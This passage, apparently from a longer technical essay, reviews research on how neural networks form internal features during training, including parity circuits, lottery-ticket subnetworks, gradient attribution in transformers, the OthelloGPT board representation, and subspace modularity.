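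If all three bits match a neuron's pattern, the signed bits add up to 3 and the neuron outputs 1. A single mismatch lowers the sum to 1, and the neuron outputs 0. Exactly one neuron is therefore active on any input, and its output weight equals the parity of that input.

A six-neuron version needs two fewer neurons because some respond to several patterns. For example, one neuron with a negative output weight is active whenever x₃ is 1 and at least one of the other two bits is −1. Its contribution is wrong for the pattern −1, −1, 1, so a second neuron detects this pattern and outweighs the first.

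There is also a solution with only four neurons, which counts instead of matching patterns. If X is the sum of the three bits, its output is

1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

The constant 1 takes up a neuron because the network has no output bias. For X = −3, −1, 1 and 3, the outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 1, which match the parity. None of the five runs ended with four neurons.

Weight decay need not favour the smaller solution, because it penalises squared weights and not the number of neurons. The squared weights of the eight neurons above add up to 16. The four-neuron solution comes to 18, even after rescaling each neuron's incoming and output weights to make the total as small as possible. (A four-neuron variant, −½ReLU(X + 1) + ½ReLU(1 − X) + 1.5·ReLU(X − 1) − 1.5·ReLU(−X − 1), also comes to 16.)

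Merrill and colleagues speculate that the trained networks use versions of the six- and eight-neuron solutions, but their only evidence is that the sizes match. Checking the signs of the incoming weights would give stronger evidence. In an eight-neuron solution of this kind, the weights from the three relevant bits should have all eight combinations of signs across the neurons.

The parity function in this experiment was unassigned but requested, since it was the label. The final group appears self-sufficient on the agreement test. Separability is harder to judge because the complement's predictions got worse, but the network had no second function that could survive. A tester could check whether the complement still gives the right labels for the training examples. The group was probably not independently trained. It grew when most training examples were near or beyond the margin, so the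 other neurons helped determine which examples still gave it a training signal.

If the network does use the eight-neuron solution, its individual neurons compute features that the labels didn't include, such as whether x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1.

### Progress before the jump

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence that training doesn't search at random for the right bits, even though accuracy jumps suddenly. They mostly trained on a stream of new examples, so the network couldn't memorise a fixed set, but accuracy still stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of their million runs did. When they repeated training from the same initial weights with different examples, the loss curves were similar, so the time to success depended mainly on the initial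 weights.

Their explanation is that the gradient already favours the relevant bits at the start. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has five input bits, its incoming and output weights are all 1, and the label is x₁x₂. The loss is −yf, which has the same gradient as the squared loss when f is near 0. Averaged over all 32 inputs, gradient descent raises the weights from x₁ and x₂ at a rate of 3/16 and lowers the other three at a rate of 1/16. The neuron can't compute the parity by itself, but its weights begin to single out the two relevant bits independently of other neurons.

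The difference is harder to detect when more bits are involved or when each step uses few examples. A relevant weight then moves like a random walk with a slight drift. After t steps, a drift of β per step moves the weight by βt, while random variation with standard deviation σ per step typically moves it by σ√t. With β = 0.01 and σ = 1, the drift overtakes the noise after about 10,000 steps. Until then the relevant weights don't stand out, although they have been drifting from the start.

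Barak and colleagues made this progress visible by plotting the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. The plot distinguished training on parity from training on noise while the loss was still flat. They also proved that an idealised network that multiplies several linear functions together has an error of at least 49% for nearly all the time before it converges, provided the parity has at least three bits and the input is long.

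The isolation test may show chance accuracy on a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) even though the part is already forming. Tracking the weights as well avoids missing this early progress, but a steadily rising curve is weak evidence by itself. Barak and colleagues point out that even the number of steps taken can predict how soon a search will finish. Training a second copy on random labels shows how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

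They also give an example in which a part can't form without the layers after it. If each unit squares its input, one hidden layer can't compute the parity of four bits, but two layers can, by combining the parities of two pairs. When the first layer trains with only a simple readout, its average gradient is zero, because nothing that layer can compute correlates with the label. When the whole network trained together, it reached perfect accuracy in all ten runs. The gradient for an early layer includes the weights of later layers, so the argument that neurons train independently at the start applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

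### Width and lucky initial weights

Barak and colleagues trained networks with up to three million hidden neurons and found that training time did not fall in proportion to the number of neurons. It levelled off as the networks grew, and the main benefit of width was that fewer runs were extremely slow. A proportional gain might be expected if neurons at first learn to pick out the relevant bits separately, since having more neurons would make an early success more likely.

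When examples are scarce, width helps much more. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), Edelman, Goel and colleagues varied the number of neurons from 10 to 100,000 and the number of training examples from 100 to a million, in about 200,000 training runs. Apart from small fluctuations, wider networks succeeded at least as often as narrower ones, and some learned from datasets on which narrow networks failed. They explain this as a parallel search. Each neuron's initial weights determine how many examples it needs to identify the relevant bits, and a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron that needs few.

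The effect is easiest to calculate when each neuron starts with only a few large incoming weights. Suppose the label is the parity of five out of 50 bits, and each neuron starts with non-zero weights from two bits chosen at random. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, 10 contain only bits that determine the label, so a neuron has a 0.8% chance of starting with such a pair. The chance that at least one neuron starts with such a pair is 56% with 100 neurons and above 99.9% with 1,000.

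Edelman and colleagues tested how much luck matters on this task in a network with 100 neurons. After training, they kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those weights to their initial values and trained the five without the other 95. These five neurons learned quickly, while most groups of five with new random weights did not. Edelman and colleagues conclude that the important neurons were unusually lucky from the start. These five could also learn the function without the other 95, though in the full network their updates may still have depended on the rest.

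### Training a part alone

This experiment follows a method that Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced. Their hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in at most the same number of steps. Unlike the untrained subnetworks that already work with random weights, this one has to be trained. To find it, they:

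1. Saved the network's initial weights and trained it.
2. Removed a fraction of the weights with the smallest magnitudes.
3. Returned the remaining weights to their initial values.
4. Trained the smaller network, and repeated the removal and reset to shrink it further.

In a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network did. With the same connections but new random initial weights, the subnetwork took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss as it did with its original ones, and its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. The subnetwork's performance therefore depended on its particular initial weights as well as on which connections it kept.

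Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD finds and trains a subset of well-initialised weights within the full network, but they didn't test this. Their experiment shows that the subnetwork can train alone, not that its updates were independent of the other weights when the full network trained. The mask also depends on a complete training run of the full network, so even when the subnetwork trains alone, it starts with information that the rest of the network helped to produce.

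Later work weakened the case for independence further. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, report that except in fairly small networks, the method works only if the weights are reset to a checkpoint from some way into training. In their experiments with ResNet20, an image network, subnetworks trained poorly from the original random weights and better from later checkpoints, until the gain levelled off. Such a subnetwork may need the rest of the network early in training, even if it can then finish training alone.

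Adnan and colleagues also partly explain why a mask fails with new initial weights. Hidden neurons have no fixed order, so the mask may keep the wrong connections. They trained two full networks, matched neurons with similar activity, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. The rearranged mask gave higher accuracy than the original. So the first network's mask contains some information that applies to other networks, but finding the right arrangement still required training both networks in full. They also cite earlier evidence that a subnetwork found by Frankle and Carbin's method largely relearns the solution it came from. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add that the field has no agreed experimental setting, which makes results hard to compare.

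Applying the method to a part that computes one feature raises another difficulty. Frankle and Carbin's subnetworks had to do the whole task, so they could train on the original labels. In the eight-input network from the first section, h1 computes only "a and b", while the labels also include 2c. Suppose h1 keeps its incoming weights from a and b, its bias and its output weight, and trains alone on the original labels. Its best output is 0.75 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which has a total squared error of 8.5 over the eight inputs. If it stayed a detector for "a and b", its error would be at least 14. Without h2 to handle c, training would therefore turn h1 into something other than a detector.

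### Tracking features in a language model

Retraining parts of a large language model is rarely practical, but some developers publish checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It examines one middle layer of each model at 32 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000.

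The study used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes in a layer's activity from all the checkpoints at once. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would have required matching latents across checkpoints. For each input, the crosscoder computes a single set of latent values, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activity with a different set of output weights (a decoder). The training loss penalises large decoder weights for active latents, so a latent that doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint gets a decoder norm near zero there. The norm therefore measures how strongly the latent is present at each checkpoint.

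Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random initial network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, when the directions of most latents also changed sharply. Before then, the models had mainly learned how often each token (a word or piece of a word) occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Latents that respond to the previous token usually appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most latents that help continue a repeated sequence appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

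Ge and colleagues also asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 latents. Those the model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak, at 0.31, and accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

To connect latents with behaviour, they studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Latents for plural nouns appeared before those that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". The most important latent changed more than once during training. At each checkpoint, removing a few dozen of the most important latents disrupted the task, and keeping only a few dozen preserved much of the model's performance.

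These removals show what the model uses at a given checkpoint, but not why training produced it. The order in which the latents appear doesn't show this either. The latents for plural nouns may have helped the later ones form, or the two groups may have developed separately, with the later ones taking longer because their patterns are rarer or harder to learn.

The method also makes it hard to say exactly when a feature appeared. The crosscoder calculates each latent's value from the activity at all the checkpoints, so the value at step 1,000 may rely on information from step 100,000. A large decoder norm at the earlier step then means that the model's activity varied with the latent, but the model may not yet have separated the feature from others that occur with it. A tester should check this by training a probe on that checkpoint alone, as Ge and colleagues did in an appendix to validate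 the norms. Gaps between checkpoints, such as the one from step 34,000 to step 47,000, also make any date less precise. And a latent is a direction in the layer's activity, so it doesn't identify the weights that compute the feature.

A tester can check whether one feature helped another form by changing the training. In the agreement example, the tester could restart from a checkpoint saved before the phrase-ending latents appear and remove the plural-noun direction from the layer's activity at every step. A second run would remove a random direction of similar strength instead. If the phrase-ending latents form late or not at all in the first run but form as usual in the second, the plural-noun latents probably contributed to them. A less disruptive approach is to leave the training unchanged and split the gradient by source.

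## Tracing the training signal behind an unrequested feature

Rofin and colleagues split the gradient by source to explain why a network trained to predict the next token also learns features it doesn't need for that prediction, such as the state of an Othello square that has no effect on the next legal moves.

Two properties of transformers make this possible. Attention heads at later positions use activations from earlier ones, so a value computed at one position can affect later predictions. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so a weight change that improves one prediction alters the computation at every other position.

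### An exact split of the gradient

Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The method picks one layer and one position i, and calls the activity there r. It then computes the gradient of each Lⱼ twice. The first, gⱼ, is the ordinary gradient. The second, sⱼ, uses a stop-gradient, which means that backpropagation treats r as a constant. The network's outputs stay the same, but sⱼ leaves out every contribution that passes through r. The three components are:

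direct = gᵢ − sᵢ

pre-cached = Σ (gⱼ − sⱼ), over all positions j after i

shared = Σ sⱼ, over all positions j

The direct component is the signal from the next token that passes through r. The pre-cached component is the signal through r from later predictions, which depend on r through attention. The shared component is everything that bypasses r. Positions before i contribute nothing to the first two components because they can't attend to r. The three components sum exactly to the full gradient, since each sⱼ is added once and subtracted once.

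A network with two positions and one weight illustrates the split. The weight w multiplies both inputs, giving r₁ = w·x₁ and r₂ = w·x₂. The prediction at position 1 does not depend on r₁, and the prediction at position 2 is r₁ + r₂. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the label at position 2 is 3, w starts at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The error is then −3, and the gradient for w is −3 × (1 + 2) = −9. For r₁, this gradient splits into a direct component of 0, a pre-cached component of −3 and a shared component of −6. Gradient descent raises w to 1, so r₁ comes to equal x₁ even though the prediction at position 1 does not depend on it.

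The labels depend on which activity the tester chose. For r₂, the same gradient of −9 consists of a direct component of −6 and a shared component of −3.

The "shared" component also includes any signal from later positions that read position i at a layer below the chosen one, since that signal bypasses r as well. A large shared component therefore doesn't always come from the network using the same weights at another position.

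### From gradients to features

A gradient component can be large without helping to form the feature. To measure its effect on the feature, Rofin and colleagues first train the network to the end and fit a linear probe, whose weights give a direction v in the layer's activity. They then define the feature mismatch between the current weights θ and the final weights θ* for a given input:

R(θ) = ½ (v·r(θ) − v·r(θ*))²

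The influence of a gradient component G is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the weights move along G:

I(G) = dR(θ + εG)/dε at ε = 0, which equals ∇R · G

Gradient descent moves the weights along −G, so a positive influence means that the component brings the feature closer to its final form. Adding up a component's influence over all training steps gives its integrated influence. If the step size η is small, the three integrated influences together account for the mismatch at the start of training:

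R(θ₀) ≈ η Σₜ [I(direct) + I(pre-cached) + I(shared)]

In the two-position network, the final weight and the direction v are both 1. The mismatch for r₁ starts at ½ and its gradient is −1, so the influences at the first step are 0, 3 and 6. A step with η = 0.01 raises w to 0.09 and lowers the mismatch by 0.086, close to the predicted 0.09. Over the whole run, the pre-cached component accounts for a third of the change and the shared component for two thirds.

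The method needs a second training run with the same initial weights, random seed and order of examples, because the probe directions and final weights are unknown until the first run ends. Rofin and colleagues also had to adapt the method to their optimiser, Adam, which averages recent gradients and rescales each weight's step by the size of those gradients. They keep a separate average for each of the three components but apply the same rescaling to all of them, so that the components still add up to the actual step.

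### Blocking one source at a time

Influence describes a training run as it happened. Rofin and colleagues also changed the training to find out what happens without one of the sources.

The first change, myopic training, comes from Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Later positions can still read earlier activity, but their losses send no gradient back into it. The network therefore gets no training signal to compute something at one position for the sake of a later one. Wu and colleagues called such computation pre-caching and contrasted it with breadcrumbs, which are features that help the current prediction and happen to be useful later too.

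One synthetic task requires pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x, and the label is sometimes x and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing sin(10x) for the current number doesn't help predict the current label. A two-layer transformer with ordinary training still computed it, and reached a scaled loss between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the label was the sum. With myopic training, the loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering 0.

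The second change, untied training, uses one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. The later set still takes the earlier set's activity as input, and gradients still flow back through attention. But because the weights are no longer shared, a feature learned after the chosen position doesn't automatically appear before it.

Rofin and colleagues combined the two changes on two small tasks. In both, each sequence has ten random tokens followed by ten that depend on them. In Majority, the later tokens come from the most frequent tokens so far. In Conditioned Majority, they come from the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first part. The features of interest were "the most frequent token so far" and "the preceding token is A". Neither feature helps predict the next token while the sequence is still random. The table gives average accuracy, in percent,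 on the first token that can be predicted.

| Task | Ordinary | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 99 | 100 | 76 | 76 |

Majority needs only one attention step, from the first predictable position back to the random tokens, so myopic training does little harm. Conditioned Majority needs two, because the first layer has to mark each token that follows an "A" before the second can collect the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help the prediction at its own position, so myopic training doesn't reward the first layer for making it.

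In both tasks, probes recovered the feature from the random part least reliably when both sources were blocked, and restoring either source improved recovery. In Majority, the influence on the feature was mostly shared during the random part and became mostly direct at the tenth token, where the feature first helps predict the next token. The network learned to count because counting was useful later in the sequence, and it also counted earlier because it used the same weights there.

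For Conditioned Majority, pre-caching clearly produced the feature in the untied network, but the ordinary network showed no clear pattern, and probes found the feature less reliably there. Rofin and colleagues suggest that shared gradients from the second half led the ordinary network to learn a less robust shortcut, which would mean that sharing weights can also hinder a feature.

### How researchers found the Othello board

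Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change the colour of discs placed long before, so a list of the moves played does not directly give the colour of each disc on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the name of the square chosen at each turn. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it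 from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% when trained on an untrained network. They also adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 mistakes per case on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

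In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe was then up to 99.6% accurate. Linear probes for colour had failed because colour is an XOR of owner and turn. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on black's turn or to the opponent on white's turn. The hidden layer in the earlier probe was probably computing this XOR. Adding the linear probe's direction to the network's activity also changed the predicted moves, with an average of 0.10 mistakes per case.

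The probe could still be highly accurate if the network represented only where players had placed discs, and not which discs had changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by comparing the probe with a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe for disc ownership was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline's accuracy and a perfect score, so the network does track the colour changes.

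The network may not always use the board it computes to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when many of the empty squares are legal moves and a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

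### Evidence that the board model is fragile

Later work found weaknesses in such networks that accurate moves and accurate probes had not revealed. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier study of a network trained on championship games. The network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. The network trained on random games didn't have these problems. Cao and colleagues found that it largely follows the rules, although the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises to 7.1% late in the game. This is compatible with the very low error rate above, which counts only the top prediction.

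In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on many small datasets whose labels depended only on the board, to test how the networks would generalise. A network that generalises from the board should treat two move sequences alike when they lead to the same board and differently when they lead to different ones. The networks instead tended to generalise from the set of legal next moves, so they could treat two different boards as nearly the same if both allowed the same moves.

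*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) is more favourable to the hypothesis. It compared internal representations across models of different architectures and sizes, and presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. These findings can all be true, because a network may represent the whole board but some squares more reliably than others.

### Where the signal for the board comes from

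Rofin and colleagues tested whether a square's usefulness explains the difference. They trained a six-layer network on 5.12 million random games and called an occupied square useful in a given position if changing its owner would change the set of legal next moves. Linear probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

They measured influence on 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the integrated influence.

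| Component | Square affects the next legal moves | Square doesn't affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The next move clearly helps to train the representation of useful squares but has no detectable effect on the representation of useless ones. The shared component is positive for both kinds of square, and its intervals for the two overlap widely. The pre-cached component is small, and it is clearly above zero only for useless squares. If we estimate each component by the midpoint of its interval, the shared component provides about 89% of the combined influence for useless squares and 55% for useful ones.

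Most of the training signal for a useless square therefore doesn't pass through the activity at that position. The natural explanation is that the network learns to track a square when its owner matters, and uses the same weights to track it when the owner doesn't. Useful squares get about twice as much combined influence as useless ones, which fits the finding that networks are best at distinguishing boards that allow different moves.

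That link is plausible but not proven. Rofin and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning test on a network trained without the direct component. They also trained only one network for this experiment, so the intervals don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. They describe the results for individual positions as noisy.

The definition of a useless square can also include squares that matter in combination. If a move captures discs along two lines, changing the owner of one disc in either line may leave the move legal, so both squares can count as useless. But changing both discs can make the move illegal, so a network that ignored both squares would sometimes be wrong.

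The network may still need pre-caching even though the pre-cached influence is small. A myopic version trained less stably, predicted moves less well and represented the board much less accurately. This may be because the board depends on other values that the network has to compute in advance, such as which discs changed colour on an earlier turn. The influence figures for a square at one layer don't count the pre-caching of those other values as pre-caching of the square.

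### Results in language models

We have no complete list of the features needed to predict language, so it is harder to say which ones are useless. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on short children's stories and studied 20 grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, and how far into the original story each token came. Probes recovered nearly all of these features about equally well from ordinary and myopic models. For the grammatical features, the direct influence was larger than the pre-cached influence in every layer, but for position in the story, the pre-cached influence was larger in the two middle layers.

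Myopic training raised the models' loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so pre-caching clearly helped with something other than simple grammar. Wu and colleagues had found a much smaller increase in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, from 3.28 to 3.40. They also found that the difference grew with size among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although those models had received ordinary training before the myopic training began. The large effect in the tiny story models doesn't fit a simple rule that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The data and training length also differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

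Repeating the training of a large model costs too much, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Gemma 2, a 2024 model with about two billion parameters. They removed one sparse-autoencoder latent at position i and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the KL divergence d for each later token:

Q = (sum of d over tokens after the next one) / (d for the next token)

A high Q means the latent mostly affects later tokens. Under certain assumptions, including that the model fits its data perfectly, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the final weights. Latents related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more likely to have a very high or very low Q. One latent that responded to class and method definitions in programs had a Q of about 13,700.

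They also trained linear maps to predict tokens several steps ahead. High-Q latents contributed less to these predictions than low-Q latents. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in which future tokens can be read from a model's activity because the features that help predict the next token often help predict later ones too.

Q is weak evidence about how a latent formed. It measures which predictions the latent affects in the finished model, but the signal may have been different earlier in training. It also leaves out the shared component, which was the largest source for useless Othello squares.

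### What this means for "decides on its own"

No label in the Othello data gives the owner of a square, so the feature is unrequested, but its source in the loss can still be identified. The network could compute the feature because the next prediction requires it, because a later prediction requires it, or because it learned to do so elsewhere. Saying that the network "decided" to track the board hides the difference between these explanations. The third is the furthest from a decision, since the feature needn't serve any purpose at the position where it appears.

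The split doesn't show that a part trained independently, because every component contains prediction errors. Those errors depend on the whole network's output, as they did for neurons that share an output.

The method also doesn't identify a part by itself, because it follows a direction in a layer's activity, not a set of weights. But influence is a sum over weights, since ∇R · G multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. A tester could use a mask to add up only the terms for the weights in the candidate part. This would show how much of the feature's formation went through that part and which component drove it.

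### Limits of the method

The method can trace only features that a linear probe can read. If Rofin and colleagues had probed for black and white discs instead of the current player's and the opponent's, the probe would have given them poor directions to trace, even though the network tracks the board.

Using the final weights as the reference causes two further problems. A network may first represent a feature in one direction and later in another, as seems to have happened with many latents in the Pythia models. The method doesn't count progress in the earlier direction, or may even count it as negative. The mismatch can also fall without the network learning to detect the feature. Suppose the final activity along v is 5 without the feature and 6 with it, while the initial activity is 0 in both cases. If half the inputs have the feature, moving the activity to 5.5 for every input removes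 more than 99% of the average mismatch, but the network still can't distinguish the two cases. Probes trained on checkpoints would reveal this.

The formula for integrated influence is a first-order approximation, so it becomes inaccurate when steps are large. In the two-position network, a step with η = 0.1 would lower the mismatch by 0.495, but the formula predicts 0.9, which is more than the whole mismatch. The split of each gradient would still be exact.

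The practical obstacle is the second training run, which has to follow the first exactly and needs extra gradient calculations for every layer, position and feature the tester wants to study. Even for their small Othello network, Rofin and colleagues had only enough compute to examine a quarter of the squares. For a large model, a tester who didn't plan for this before training will usually have only the final weights and perhaps some checkpoints, which aren't enough to reconstruct the integrated influence.

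## Judging features that share neurons

A network can compute a feature without giving it any neurons of its own. Removing whole neurons may then disturb several functions at once, even if the network keeps those functions perfectly separate. This happens in the eight-input network, with output h1 + 2·h2, if a later layer holds only the sum and difference of the two hidden values:

z1 = h1 + h2

z2 = h1 − h2

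output = 1.5·z1 − 0.5·z2

The output is the same as before on every input. (These two neurons don't apply a ReLU because z2 can be negative.) The table shows how three removals affect the output.

| "a and b" | c | Intact | z1 set to 0 | z2 set to 0 | Direction (1, 1) removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

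With z1 at zero, the output is 0 whether both features are present or neither is. With z2 at zero, the output is 1.5 when either feature occurs alone. Removing either neuron therefore damages both functions, so a tester who works with whole neurons would conclude that the network doesn't separate them.

But h1 always adds equal amounts to z1 and z2, so it contributes in the direction (1, 1), while h2 contributes in the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the average of z1 and z2 from both removes the direction (1, 1), leaving z1 = h2, z2 = −h2 and an output of 2c. Replacing both values with their average removes the direction (1, −1) instead and leaves h1. Together, the two removals give a clean double dissociation between subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activity (here, a single direction each).

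### More features than neurons

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, we multiply the activity by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add the results. If the total is above ¼, we count the feature as present.

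If one feature occurs alone, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½. If two features occur together, their readings are each ½ and the absent feature's is −1. The directions cancel only when all three occur, so the readout is right in seven of the eight cases. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Larger layers have room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, so their features interfere with each other much less than these three do.

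However, removing one feature's direction can now damage the others. If we remove (1, 0), the first feature disappears, and the other two still work when they occur separately. When they occur together, their activity adds up to (−1, 0), which the removal also erases. No change of coordinates avoids this problem, because three directions in a plane can't be independent. In a layer with n neurons, at most n features can each have a subspace that we can remove without affecting the others. Two features in a large layer may overlap so little that they look fully separate, so finding no interference between one pair is weak evidence about the layer as a whole.

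### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separable subspaces in networks whose neurons respond to a mixture of tasks. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix Q, then assign some of the resulting coordinates to function A, some to function B and the rest to a residual. They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

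- *Unit-level*: Q may only reorder the neurons, so each function needs neurons of its own.
- *Orthogonal*: Q may rotate the activity, which preserves lengths and angles.
- *Linear*: Q may be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

The sum-and-difference network is modular at the orthogonal level but not at the unit level. A network with z1 = h1 + h2, z2 = h2 and output z1 + z2 is modular only at the linear level. Here h1 points along (1, 0) and h2 along (1, 1), 45° apart. Rotating the axes so that one lies along (1, 1), then setting that coordinate to zero, leaves ½h1 in z1 and −½h1 in z2. These cancel in the output, so the network loses both functions. The coordinates z1 − z2 and z2 recover h1 and h2 exactly, and setting either to zero before mapping back to z1 and z2 removes only that function.

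To score a pair of subspaces, Saha and colleagues remove each in turn and measure the accuracy of both functions. Let S₁ and S₂ be the drops in each function when its own subspace is missing, and C₁ and C₂ the drops when the other function's subspace is missing. The double dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

The index is the weaker of the two intended effects minus the worse of the two side effects. It is described as approaching 1 for a perfect dissociation, but its highest possible value depends on the task. In the sum-and-difference network, removing the two directions has the same effects as removing h1 and h2 in the original, so accuracy drops by 0.25 on "a and b" and by 0.5 on c. The index is only 0.25, even though there are no side effects. It is 1 when calculated with recall instead of accuracy.

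### Two tasks in a recurrent network

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 tasks from psychology and neuroscience, then compared two tasks that have little in common. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. Earlier researchers had found clusters of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues found a similar difference: 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks under softplus, compared with 30% under tanh.

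| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level figures come from ranking units by how much more their activity varied on one task than on the other. A poor ranking doesn't explain the zero for tanh, since a trained search for a better assignment of units reached only 0.08. A response counted as correct if it was within 36° of the target, so a network that responded in random directions would be right one time in five. The index therefore can't go above about 0.8 unless a removal makes the network systematically wrong. The softplus networks come close to that limit, and the tanh result of 0.47 is more than half of it.

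In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a signal for which one to report. Unit-level and orthogonal searches found almost no dissociation. The linear search reached an index of 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each subspace. The intact networks were about 87% accurate and chance was 50%, so the index could hardly have exceeded 0.37.

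An experiment on the same networks shows why the tester can't simply remove a probe's direction. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence (R² = 0.77). Removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network didn't depend on that direction even though it carried information about motion.

### Whether the search creates the subspaces

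Training a map could create a separation, just as training a mask can create a detector. Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts, one for each subspace, which had to produce the right answers for their tasks. This objective doesn't reward Q when removing one subspace spares the other task, so it doesn't build in the dissociation. But every 100 passes through the data, they scored the current map with an approximate version of the index, and they kept the map with the best score. The linear figures of 0.70 and 0.47 match the highest values across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried. They measured the final index on new trials, but choosing the best of several settings can still make the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

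The most convincing control uses overlapping tasks, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. For this pair and another overlapping pair, the linear search never got above 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. The search therefore can't separate every pair of tasks the network has learned.

Two other controls used the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps averaged 0.261. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Shuffled answers are as weak a control here as random labels are for a mask search, but the random maps show that flexibility alone isn't enough to match the learned maps' score.

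These results are good evidence that the trained networks already kept the unrelated tasks apart, but weaker evidence that each subspace computes its task. In the 11-task networks, an input signal identifies the task on every trial. Removing a subspace that carries this signal could ruin one task and spare the other, even if both tasks used the same machinery afterwards. The overlapping tasks count against this explanation, because they also have separate signals but didn't dissociate. A tester could settle the question by removing the rest of the subspace and leaving the task signal intact.

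### Pictures and sentences

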